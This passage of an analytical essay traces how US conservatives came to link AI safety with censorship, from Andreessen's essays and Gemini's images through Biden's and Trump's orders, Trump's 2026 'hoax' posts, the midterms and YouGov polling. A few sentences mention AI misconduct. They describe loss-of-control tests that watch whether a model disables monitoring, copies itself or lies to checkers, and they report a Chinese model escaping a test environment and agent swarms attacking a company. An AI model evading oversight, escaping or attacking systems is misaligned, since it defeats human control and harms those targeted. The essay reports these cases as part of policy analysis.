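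The two studies' results may differ because they offered people different choices. Kozyreva and colleagues asked people to choose between removing a post and doing nothing, and often told them that serious harm had followed. Pradel and colleagues also offered warning labels and reduced visibility, which attract people who want a milder response. A poll that offers removal as the only action can therefore make the public look more eager to delete posts than it is.

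Democrats were much more protective of gay people than Republicans, but they were also more likely to act against rude or threatening posts about a Christian. In a second experiment, 3,734 people saw posts attacking a Democrat or a Republican. Democrats were about 6 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want action, even when the victim was a Republican. Pradel and colleagues found little sign that people in either party mainly wanted to protect their own side.

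*Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what people want removed from how much they want removed. It surveyed 3,357 Americans in December 2023, asking them to judge hateful posts about Black, Jewish, Palestinian or white people. Both parties prioritized removing posts against Black and Jewish people over posts against white people. The main difference between the parties was that only Democrats also prioritized removing posts against Palestinians. Neither party was harsher on posts by its opponents.

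The parties still disagreed about how much to moderate. Democrats were generally 10 to 20 points more likely to remove a post or deactivate an account, and the gap reached 25 points for removing posts that described people as less than human. Each party also misjudged the other. Democrats thought Republicans would remove fewer posts attacking Black people than they did, and more posts attacking white people. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove posts attacking white people and, by a wide margin, antisemitic posts. Someone who thinks the other party wants to protect only its favoured groups may see a plot in what is mostly a difference in tolerance for offensive speech.

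The severity of the harm may matter most for AI. In the experiment by Kozyreva and colleagues, people were 9 points more likely to remove a post and 19 points more likely to suspend its author when the post had led to severe harm, such as deaths, than when it had done no harm. Severe harm increased Republicans' willingness to remove a post at least as much as Democrats'. So a Republican who would leave a false claim about vaccines online might still want a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make a pandemic virus. None of these experiments tested attitudes toward dangerous instructions, so we can't tell from them how the parties would divide over such a refusal.

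## How did AI safety come to be linked with censorship?

By 2022, tens of millions of conservatives, centrists and libertarians thought big technology companies' speech rules favoured the left. That year, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller warned people who work on catastrophic AI risk that this group would mistake "AI safety" for a plan for automated, partisan censorship.

AI companies had encouraged people to link safety with censorship. OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, and later stopped users of its image generator DALL-E from making realistic faces. It called these limits safety measures, though the harms it had in mind were things like spam and fake photographs. People on the left also complained about AI companies' filters, for example that they block sex education, so the dispute over chatbots didn't have to follow party lines.

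### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm a16z, published the best-known early version of the charge in June 2023. His essay discussed five fears about AI, including that it will kill everyone and that its "harmful" outputs will ruin society. He used "AI alignment" to mean efforts to prevent harmful outputs, although researchers mostly use it to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

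Andreessen wrote that he had closely watched the "trust and safety" fights at social media companies, and that the same concerns about hate speech and misinformation were "being directly transferred" to AI. He granted that every platform has to restrict some material, such as child pornography or incitement to violence. But he thought any system for removing the worst material would keep growing, because officials and activists would always ask for more removals. He expected the consequences to be far greater with AI, because it would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world".

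Andreessen dismissed the fear of extinction on separate grounds, arguing that software has no desires, that nobody can test the warnings, and that some of the people who give them are paid to do so or belong to something like a cult. He noted that the "original AI safety people" resented how talk of hate speech had taken over their subject. He accepted only one of the five fears, that AI would help bad people do bad things. Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) reprinted that passage, in which he included terrorists and hostile governments among the bad people. A reader who agreed with the whole passage could still have wanted chatbots to refuse to help build weapons.

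Those distinctions were easy to miss. The headline of Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023) came from the part about speech and also mentioned his attack on "doomers", a common insult for people who fear extinction. Someone who saw only the headline could easily have concluded that the doomers were the thought police.

Andreessen dropped the distinction four months later. In a manifesto that Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) criticised, he described a sixty-year campaign "against technology and against life" that went by many names, including "existential risk" and "trust and safety". But he also listed "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "the limits of growth", which have little to do with speech. People can use any of these ideas to argue for slowing technology down, so Andreessen might have grouped them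 together even if platforms had never moderated content.

### Gemini's pictures and Musk's "safety"

Republicans' most memorable example came from Google's chatbot, Gemini. In February 2024, users asked it for pictures of historical figures and got Black founding fathers, a female pope, and Black or Asian German soldiers from the Nazi era. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and admitted the error. It said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

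Axios' *AI safety's partisan battlefield* (2024) describes how such rules came about. Chatbots learn from nearly the whole internet, including its lies and slurs. Retraining them to stick to facts would have taken many months and a lot of money, so companies in a hurry to sell them added partial fixes called "guardrails". A guardrail meant to stop an image generator from drawing only white professionals could make it change the race of the founding fathers if the guardrail was too strong. On this account, the Gemini pictures resulted more from haste than from a plan to re-educate anyone. But users couldn't tell that from the pictures, and many on the right took them as proof that the technology companies had let ideology override the facts.

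The affair had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but people confused the two, partly because companies used the word "guardrails" for both their rules about race and their rules about nerve gas.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, told an audience in May 2024 that AI "should not be taught to lie", even when the truth is "politically incorrect". Axios describes Musk as trying to make "AI safety" mean removing the guardrails against racism, antisemitism and other offensive speech. It also notes that he has limited the speech of X users who criticised him.

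Musk has also warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and in 2023 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would be less likely to wipe people out. He links censorship to safety by arguing that teaching an AI to say polite falsehoods is itself dangerous. Unlike Andreessen's argument, which gave people a reason to distrust alignment work, Musk's gave them another reason to fear AI. Republicans who accept it should therefore become more worried, which is the opposite of what the censorship explanation predicts.

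### Biden's order put both subjects in one text

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), a long order on AI. The table separates the first part's wording on speech and bias from its wording on catastrophe.

| Part of the order | Speech and bias | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraph | "discrimination, bias, and disinformation" | "risks to national security" |
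| Guiding principles | equity and civil rights | dangers from biotechnology and cyberattacks |
| Definition of "red-teaming" | "harmful or discriminatory outputs" | unforeseen behaviour and misuse |
| Definition of the most dangerous models | none | help with weapons or cyberattacks, and evading human control |
| Tests by the Department of Energy | none | nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats |

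The two subjects overlap most in how Biden's order defined red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The order required companies building the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. Under its definition, a company that had tested whether its model could help make a biological weapon might also have had to report whether the model produced discriminatory text. Republicans who said the order mixed security with social policy were right about that.

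Critics had less reason to call Biden's executive order censorship. Its opening list of harms includes disinformation, and Biden asked for ways to label AI-made content, but the order did not bar models from producing any opinion or let officials delete posts. Defense One (2024) describes two of its early results, neither of which limits what anyone may write. One was guidance on how federal agencies use AI in areas such as government benefits, and the other was a rule against discrimination in health programmes.

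### From the campaign trail to Paris

Within weeks, at a rally in late 2023, Trump promised to repeal the order and to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to Defense One.

The Republican Party (2024) gave AI two sentences in its platform the following July, between passages on cryptocurrency and space. It promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas", and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform listed the harm to innovation before the complaint about ideas. It did not mention that the order also dealt with weapons and loss of control.

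At least one critic of the order objected to how Biden issued it rather than to what it said about bias. R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* quotes Adam Thierer of that free-market think tank, who thought that issuing such a long order without Congress "quickly politicized this issue" just as members of both parties were moving towards a law. If Thierer is right, an order only about biological weapons might also have caused a partisan fight.

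In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu released a report on AI. The report had 253 pages and 89 recommendations, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). The next day, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee released *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI in order to suppress speech.

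In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Harriet Hageman, a Republican congresswoman who sat on the subcommittee responsible, writes that an interim report in February 2024 accused the National Science Foundation of paying universities and non-profit groups to develop AI tools that could censor online speech "at scale". That complaint was about using AI to remove what people write. The December report added a complaint about government influence over AI itself. Neither complaint was about preventing a catastrophe, but both made "AI" and "censorship" a familiar pair of words for Republican voters.

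Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later the White House told officials to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under it. The review covered the work on weapons and loss of control as well as the work on equity, because Biden had put them in the same order.

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He noted that "AI safety" had been the title of an earlier conference, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments discussed catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Vance wanted to discuss "AI opportunity" instead, and thought governments were "too risk-averse". In this passage, he objected to safety because he saw it as too much caution.

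Vance complained separately about speech, promising that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship" (Fox News, 2025). He also brought up image generators that had made George Washington black, according to The European Conservative's *JD Vance Chides von der Leyen for Censorship and Overregulation*. He accepted that some online protection is legitimate, and contrasted stopping a predator from reaching a child with stopping an adult from reading what a government considers misinformation. He did not say whether an AI's refusal to explain how to make a weapon would be legitimate protection or censorship.

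Regulation got at least as much attention as free speech. CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* led with the warning to European governments against tightening their rules on American companies. Someone who heard Vance's whole speech could have disliked AI safety for its cost, its caution, its association with censorship, or any combination of these.

### The AI Safety Institute gets a new name

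Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the connection more directly in June 2025, when he complained of censorship as he turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His department's statement doesn't give an example of anything the institute had censored. The institute could not order a company to change or withhold a model, because it tested models under voluntary agreements.

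Lutnick then promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", and in the next sentence that their systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, called this language "somewhat contradictory". According to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick described the new center at an event the same day as a place where people "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", which would also have been a fair description of the old one.

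Lutnick's department condemned censorship but kept the tests for dangerous capabilities, which suggests that officials could tell safety testing apart from censorship, though voters who heard only the announcement might not have seen the difference.

The center later took on work that did concern speech, when the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The plan also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guide to AI risk, while continuing to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. It separated weapons testing from American arguments about speech, as some people who worry about catastrophe had been asking.

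### The order on "woke AI"

Trump signed an order on "woke AI" the day the plan came out. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be "truth-seeking", meaning that they answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty, and "ideologically neutral", meaning that they do not slant their answers towards "dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The neutrality rule also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A company can satisfy this rule partly by disclosing the instructions it gives the model. Officials must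 make exceptions, where appropriate, for national security systems.

The order is entirely about speech and bias, but it uses the language of catastrophe, describing DEI as "an existential threat to reliable AI". One of its three examples is a model that told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even if doing so were the only way to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The other two are about pictures, including the altered popes, founding fathers and Vikings. The nuclear example fits Musk's argument better than Andreessen's, because the complaint is that a model with bad priorities might let millions of people die. Researchers who study catastrophic risk would also want to know if an AI ranked avoiding misgendering above human survival, though an answer to a trick question is weak evidence of what the AI would do if it had real power.

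The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would itself promote censorship, because agencies must withhold contracts from companies whose models don't fit the government's definitions of truth and neutrality. Trump can reply that any buyer may choose what to buy and that companies can sell other models to everyone else. But maintaining two versions costs money, so a company that wants government contracts has a reason to adjust the model it sells to the public as well.

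### "Woke" in the dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company "woke" and part of the radical left. He had used "woke" in July 2025 to complain about chatbots' answers, but neither of Anthropic's conditions affected what a chatbot tells the public about race or sex. He was now also applying the word to a company that set limits on how its technology could be used.

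In April 2026, the researcher Collin Burns lost the job of leading the renamed institute after four days. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna noted that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, Burns's former employer (Khanna, 2026). He didn't suggest that the dismissal had anything to do with speech.

The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* ties Anthropic to censorship much more explicitly than Trump did. Anthropic trains its models on a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. The essay objects that people with progressive views wrote these principles and nobody voted on them. It describes the result as "an incredibly sophisticated content moderation system". It also argues that people who want to halt AI development help the censors without meaning to, because "let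 us control what AI can say" sounds moderate next to "ban all AI".

This essay contains every step of the censorship explanation, including the conclusion that the fear of runaway AI is "largely a distraction". Its author concedes, though, that some people in the field sincerely want protection against superintelligence. The author also gives reasons for doubt unrelated to speech, such as the lack of an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can), and so may have doubted the danger before thinking about what chatbots refuse to say.

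### Why the link is not groundless

AI companies gave people good reason to connect AI safety with censorship. The same usage policy commonly bans both hate speech and help with weapons, and the same department may enforce both rules. A chatbot may give nearly the same polite refusal to a request for a crude joke as to a request for a nerve agent. Most people will never ask for a nerve agent, so their only experience of "AI safety" may be a chatbot refusing to tell a joke or lecturing them about one.

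The link is also technical, because developers use similar training methods to stop a model from insulting people and to stop it from explaining how to culture a virus. If they can't get a chatbot to follow rules about politeness reliably, they probably can't get it to follow more important rules either. An offensive answer can therefore be evidence of a serious weakness, even if it does little harm itself. The people who want to prevent insults may still be a different group, with different politics, from the people who want to prevent pandemics.

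Politicians still mix the subjects. In the same letter to Lutnick, Khanna complained that the institute had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and called this a critical gap in assessing "the safety of PRC AI" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China). He also asked about a Chinese model that had attempted cyberattacks during tests and had reportedly escaped from a test environment. Almost three years after Biden's order, a leading Democrat was still using "safety" to cover both propaganda, which is a matter of speech, and a model's escape, which is close to what researchers mean by loss of control.

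### What the link gets wrong

Much of the work on catastrophic risk doesn't restrict what people can say. To test for loss of control, researchers might give a model a task in a closed computer environment and watch whether it disables its monitoring, copies itself elsewhere or lies to the people checking its work. This measures the model's behavior without refusing any user's request. Protecting a model from theft doesn't limit speech either. Even a complete halt to training larger models, which is among the most drastic proposals, would leave people free to say whatever they liked with existing models.

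Companies can also block dangerous instructions without restricting political speech. They can train a separate filter to recognise requests for help with chemical weapons, and leave the chatbot free to argue any side of the immigration debate. People who cite a chatbot's evasive answer about immigration as a reason not to test it for weapons knowledge are confusing two separate issues, either by mistake or on purpose.

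Some people have a motive to encourage the confusion. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and defending free speech wins sympathy more easily than asking for fewer inspections. Lutnick's statement attacked "censorship and regulations" together, so it could appeal both to people who resent having posts deleted and to companies that dislike paperwork.

But having a motive to link AI safety with censorship doesn't prove bad faith. Republicans were complaining about platforms' content moderation years before ChatGPT, when there was no AI safety law to defeat, and Gemini did produce the pictures that critics objected to. Andreessen's June 2023 essay also distinguished extinction from hate speech more carefully than many news reports did. The record fits a sincere dislike of speech rules that people with other goals found useful, though it can't show what any of them privately believed.

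### Who decides what a chatbot refuses?

A conservative can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still worry about who controls it. When a platform deletes a post, its author usually notices and readers can look for the same claim elsewhere, but someone who asks a chatbot a question may never learn of an argument it leaves out. If people come to use a few chatbots for schoolwork, news and medical questions, whoever decides what those chatbots refuse will have a great deal of power over what people can learn. The companies could limit what people learn without intending to, if a few hundred employees with similar politics simply agreed on what sounds reasonable.

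The worry grows when government gets involved, because powers outlast the people who first hold them. The Senate Commerce Committee cites CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, as a precedent. Congress created CISA with wide support from both parties to protect national security, but a committee document argues that under Biden it became "an unaccountable censorship agency", and that new AI agencies could go the same way. "Censorship agency" is an exaggeration, because CISA passed complaints about election posts to platforms, which then made their own decisions. But CISA's work did expand from stopping hackers to dealing with what Americans posted, and the work of an agency founded to stop AI-made plagues could expand in a similar way. The Dossier's essay asks its readers to imagine these powers under a President Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California.

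This argument applies equally to powers that conservatives hold. Trump's order on "woke AI" lets officials he appoints judge whether a model is neutral, and Musk can decide what xAI's chatbot presents as true. Someone who took the worry seriously would want limits on all of these powers. For example, a law could confine any AI testing agency to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which would address the fear of censorship while keeping the tests.

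Some cases in biology would remain hard, because a student and a terrorist may ask the same question about how a virus spreads between cells. A filter strict enough to stop the terrorist will sometimes block the student too, and a company or a government has to decide how often that is acceptable.

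## What have party leaders told their voters about AI catastrophe?

Voters are more likely to learn what their party thinks about an AI catastrophe from its best-known politicians than from venture capitalists' essays or Commerce Department press releases. Until September 2026, those politicians had said little on the subject, and their positions didn't follow party lines.

### Mixed signals from 2023 to 2025

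In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a joint framework that September. Under it, companies would have needed a licence from an independent body to develop the most advanced general-purpose models, and people could have sued AI companies for harm. Hawley had for years accused technology companies of censoring conservatives, which may have been one reason he wanted to regulate AI.

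Congress did not pass the plan, and party leaders kept sending mixed signals. In 2024 California's legislature approved a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. Elon Musk, who had just endorsed Trump, supported it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a measure meant to keep states from regulating AI. That October Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, signed the same statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

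Trump mostly talked about competition. He told an AI summit that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it". The title of the White House's post about his remarks also promised "ideologically neutral" AI, so speech issues were still part of the official message. Neither point would help a Republican voter judge whether AI could escape human control. Party leaders had hardly begun to divide on that question, which Carmines and Stimson described as something politicians do before voters.

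### The warnings and the "hoax"

In September 2026 a senior researcher at Anthropic estimated a roughly 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, his reasons included that AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. Amodei worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

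Altman agreed that weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government to help with international coordination. Musk also wanted more government oversight. In ABC News's account, these warnings were about cyberattacks and loss of control, not insults or false claims, so a voter who took them as a call for speech rules must have got that idea elsewhere.

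In Ireland that Sunday, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force, according to *‘I am the Hoax Buster’* (Stan, 2026). The next day he posted about AI seven times in almost ten hours. *Donald Trump’s High IQ Hoax* (Reese, 2026), a commentary hostile to Trump, gives the times of most of the posts.

In a post quoted in *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own* (Ewall-Wice, 2026), Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He claimed that his administration had stopped AI "people" like "Dario (Anthropic!)" from doing bad things, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and warned "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware.

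At 11:23 Trump said that the United States led in AI "by a lot" and told Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose". He meant data centres, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*. At 1:33 he called fears of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and compared them to the Russia investigation, Ukraine and his two impeachments. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also claimed that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that China would do nothing to hinder AI. Stan notes that Trump did not say where Xi had said this.

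Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) quotes from three more posts Trump made in the late afternoon. He called AI's critics "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and predicted that people would soon learn who the critics were working for. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and said the fear of robots marching into cities was even wilder than the "Global Warming Scam". He then blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" for everything he had listed as a hoax.

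This was an odd description of the people who had just given the warnings. Altman had met Trump the week before, on the sidelines of the Republican midterm convention, and Musk had helped Trump win in 2024. But in Zaller's model, people resist a message only if they can tell that it comes from the other side. Republicans might not have seen a warning from three technology executives as coming from the other side, but Trump's description gave them a reason to, whether or not it was accurate.

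House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump on narrower grounds. Raw Story reports that he pointed out the election was 49 days away and suggested that someone had created a catastrophe for the media to get worked up about. He thought the hoax was the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years, a position that does not rule out smaller dangers. According to Stan, Vice President JD Vance also backed Trump. *Trump Calls AI Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax* (Eastman, 2026) repeated the climate comparison to readers of the conservative site Legal Insurrection.

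Trump's allies were calling the panic manufactured before he did. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster*, an Axios article, that David Sacks, an influential AI adviser to Trump, had blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. The week before Trump's posts, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the new warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI. In Basu's account, Trump added his own political grievances to his Silicon Valley allies' story. This fits Zaller's later view of where party positions start.

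### The reasons they gave

The table covers statements by Johnson and Sacks and the passages these reports quote from six of Trump's seven posts. One post can count in several rows.

| Reason for dismissing the warnings | Trump's posts (out of six) | Johnson | Sacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The race with China and other countries | 3 | no | no |
| Economic growth | 2 | no | no |
| The people giving the warnings are disloyal or organised | 2 | no | yes |
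| Democrats or election politics are behind the alarm | 1 | yes | yes |
| New regulation is unnecessary or ruinous | 2 | no | no |
| Censorship or speech rules | 0 | no | no |

Trump says nothing about speech in these reports. He may have mentioned it in a line they left out, but it was clearly not his main complaint. Its absence is more telling because he had complained about "woke" AI in 2025 and could easily have done so again. Instead, he tried to discredit fear of an AI takeover by comparing it to climate change and the Russia investigation.

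Some readers may have thought of censorship anyway. Trump had called Anthropic "woke" earlier that year, and in these posts he singled out its chief executive. He also put "guardrails" in scornful quotation marks, and many conservatives associated that word with Gemini's altered founding fathers. Still, these posts could explain a drop in Republicans' fear of AI after 14 September even if the dispute over speech had no effect.

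Trump's message was also less reassuring about AI companies than about AI. He wrote that his administration had already stopped them from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. ABC News reported that the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk and that the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. A June order also dealt with testing frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. A Republican who believed everything Trump wrote might stop worrying about extinction but still want the government to watch Anthropic closely.

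### Republicans who disagreed

More than a dozen Republican members of Congress did not follow Trump, and told the news channel MS NOW within four days that they took the risks of AI seriously. MS NOW called this "an unusually broad break with Trump", according to Raw Story's summary. Most of these Republicans agreed that the party should not adopt Trump's position, but they had trouble saying what its position should be.

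Their reasons differed. Senator Thom Tillis thought the danger was real and wanted anyone who called it a hoax to look at what Anthropic and others had seen. Senator John Kennedy raised "The Terminator risk", that AI could become something like an independent species that no longer works for people. Representative Jeff Van Drew warned against being "cavalier". Senator Kevin Cramer commented on voters' opinions rather than the danger, calling Trump's stance "the least popular position in America".

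More than a dozen is a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and those who agreed with Trump had less reason to tell a reporter so. Tillis was about to retire, so he risked little by contradicting the president. Other Republicans thought the companies were trying to make money from fear. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that these members seemed to trust the technology but distrust the largest AI companies. Tillis, by contrast, treated Anthropic's findings as evidence.

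Representative Nick Langworthy, who complained of censorship in 2023, argued that Congress has a legitimate role in regulating AI. Hawley has also done both. He and Blumenthal have introduced a bill to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI systems. He has also sponsored bills to keep AI companies away from children and to make companies report jobs lost to AI.

Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, has cited censorship as a reason to regulate AI. In November 2025 he objected to a plan to stop states from regulating it, because he wanted them to be able to protect people from online censorship of political speech, apps that prey on children, and data centres that strain power and water supplies. Bannon objects that AI gives a few technology billionaires too much power over everyone else. Roytburg describes him as uniting with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders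 against AI just as Trump was pushing to speed it up.

Hawley, Langworthy and DeSantis don't fit the censorship explanation well. Their resentment of speech rules seems at least compatible with wanting to regulate AI, and DeSantis treats that resentment as a reason to regulate it. Someone who thinks technology companies abuse their power over speech may not want to trust them with something more powerful. But ordinary voters may not reason the way these three politicians do. DeSantis's concerns are also mostly about harms other than mass death or loss of control, so he could win all his demands without making a catastrophe less likely.

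Data centres split the party further. *Trump says the AI backlash is a Democratic hoax* (Stan, 2026) reports that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said the companies building them had dug their own grave. Trump had argued that communities which resisted data centres would end up "backwards and poor", but Roytburg cites a poll in which 54% of Republicans opposed a new one in their community. Republicans who disliked data centres therefore had reasons to doubt Trump on AI that had little to do with catastrophe.

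### What Democrats said

Stan reports that Democrats responded to the posts by calling on Congress to act. Congress was unlikely to do so soon, because the House had left Washington until after the midterms. It had just passed a bill about data centres' electricity costs that did not address the broader dangers. Obama also warned about AI that month, so Republicans heard about the subject from at least one very famous Democrat.

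Democrats disagreed about what to do. Sanders, an independent who votes with them in the Senate, has called for a national pause on building data centres. In 2025 Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, welcomed Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on them. After his veto, Newsom signed a milder law that year, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, is also a Democrat, so much of California's argument over catastrophic risk was between Democrats.

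Industry money made some politicians cautious. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, argues that neither party was willing to exploit public mistrust of AI companies before the midterms. The article quotes the complaint that the industry's side will "spend huge amounts of money" to defeat anyone who wants regulation. Wilkins finds the parties' reluctance strange because majorities of both parties' supporters had just told Politico that they would stop developing AI if they saw signs that it could destroy humanity.

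Merkley and Stecula found that Republicans reacted against Democrats' messages on climate change. If Republicans respond the same way on AI, they have less to react against when the Democratic Party is divided or avoids the subject. Trump told his supporters that Democrats had created the alarm about AI, but as of September 2026 the Democratic Party had not yet made AI risk a party issue.

### From the posts to the midterms

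Trump continued his attack on 19 September, when he listed "the decimation, or destruction, of AI" among the hoaxes he blamed on Democrats and wrote that it had begun with a "crazed" attack on data centres. Stan's article points out that the opposition is not purely Democratic. A New York Times and Siena College survey that week found that 47% of likely Republican voters opposed building data centres for AI, compared with 75% of Democrats. Trump also promised an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, and an AI czar to fill a post that had been vacant since March.

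On the same day, Trump asked his followers to vote on a new name for artificial intelligence, offering Superior, Extreme or Supreme Intelligence. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that two days later he again insisted that robots would not attack people any time soon and promised to speed up work on "super intelligence". In early October he announced that the White House would treat anyone who used the term "Artificial Intelligence" as an enemy. Raw Story's *'What has happened to you?'* (2026) describes a poor reception among his own supporters.

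The new name has since appeared on official pages. The White House's *Lead the World in SI* credits Trump with speeding up innovation in "super intelligence" and cutting red tape so that the country can outpace its global competitors. He gave the same reasons, growth and competition, in September. The name could also make future polls harder to interpret. Superintelligence is what many researchers fear most, and the White House now uses almost the same word for a technology it promotes. If a pollster asks whether superintelligence is dangerous, some Republicans may think the question is about Trump's economic policy.

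The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that AI was a newly prominent issue in the midterm campaigns. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Much of what voters heard about AI that autumn was therefore about issues other than catastrophe.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer newsletter, November 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the result does not show what voters thought of Trump's posts. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favoured safety measures did well. That may make politicians in both parties less afraid of the industry's money.

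Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely now, though it would still need the signature of Trump, who told his supporters that the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president. He could present a narrow law as his own idea, or as a way to control companies he already distrusts. If he refuses to sign, the Republicans in Congress who told MS NOW that the danger was real will have to choose between voting with Democrats and with him.

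Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Democratic committee chairs will then choose many of the witnesses and subjects. Republicans have so far heard the best-known warnings about AI mostly from company executives and researchers, but they may soon hear them much more often from Democratic politicians.

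## Do Republicans and Democrats now differ in how much they fear AI?

By September 2026, liberals were much more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity, although the two groups had hardly differed three years earlier. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest survey, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

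The censorship explanation instead predicts that fear will fall among people who dislike speech rules. Conservatives' fear fell by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. Talk of censorship may have kept their fear from rising as liberals' fear did, but without separate evidence of that, this result counts against the explanation.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole change. A YouGov survey of about 1,100 people includes roughly 300 liberals and 340 conservatives, so the gap between them has a margin of error of about 10 points. The change in that gap between two such surveys has a margin of about 14 points. These margins assume a random sample, but YouGov's panel is made up of volunteers. YouGov weights their answers to match the population on age, race, education, past votes and other characteristics, but weighting can't correct for every way volunteers differ from other people.

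The 17-point gap is between liberals and conservatives. The gap between Democrats and Republicans is probably smaller, because both parties include moderates.

Trump's posts calling fear of AI a hoax can't have created this gap. He wrote them on 14 September, and YouGov had published its results by the next day. Its surveys usually take several days, so most, and probably all, of the interviews took place before the posts. Some people may have answered after the first of Anthropic's warnings that month.

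### Fear of extinction between 2023 and 2026

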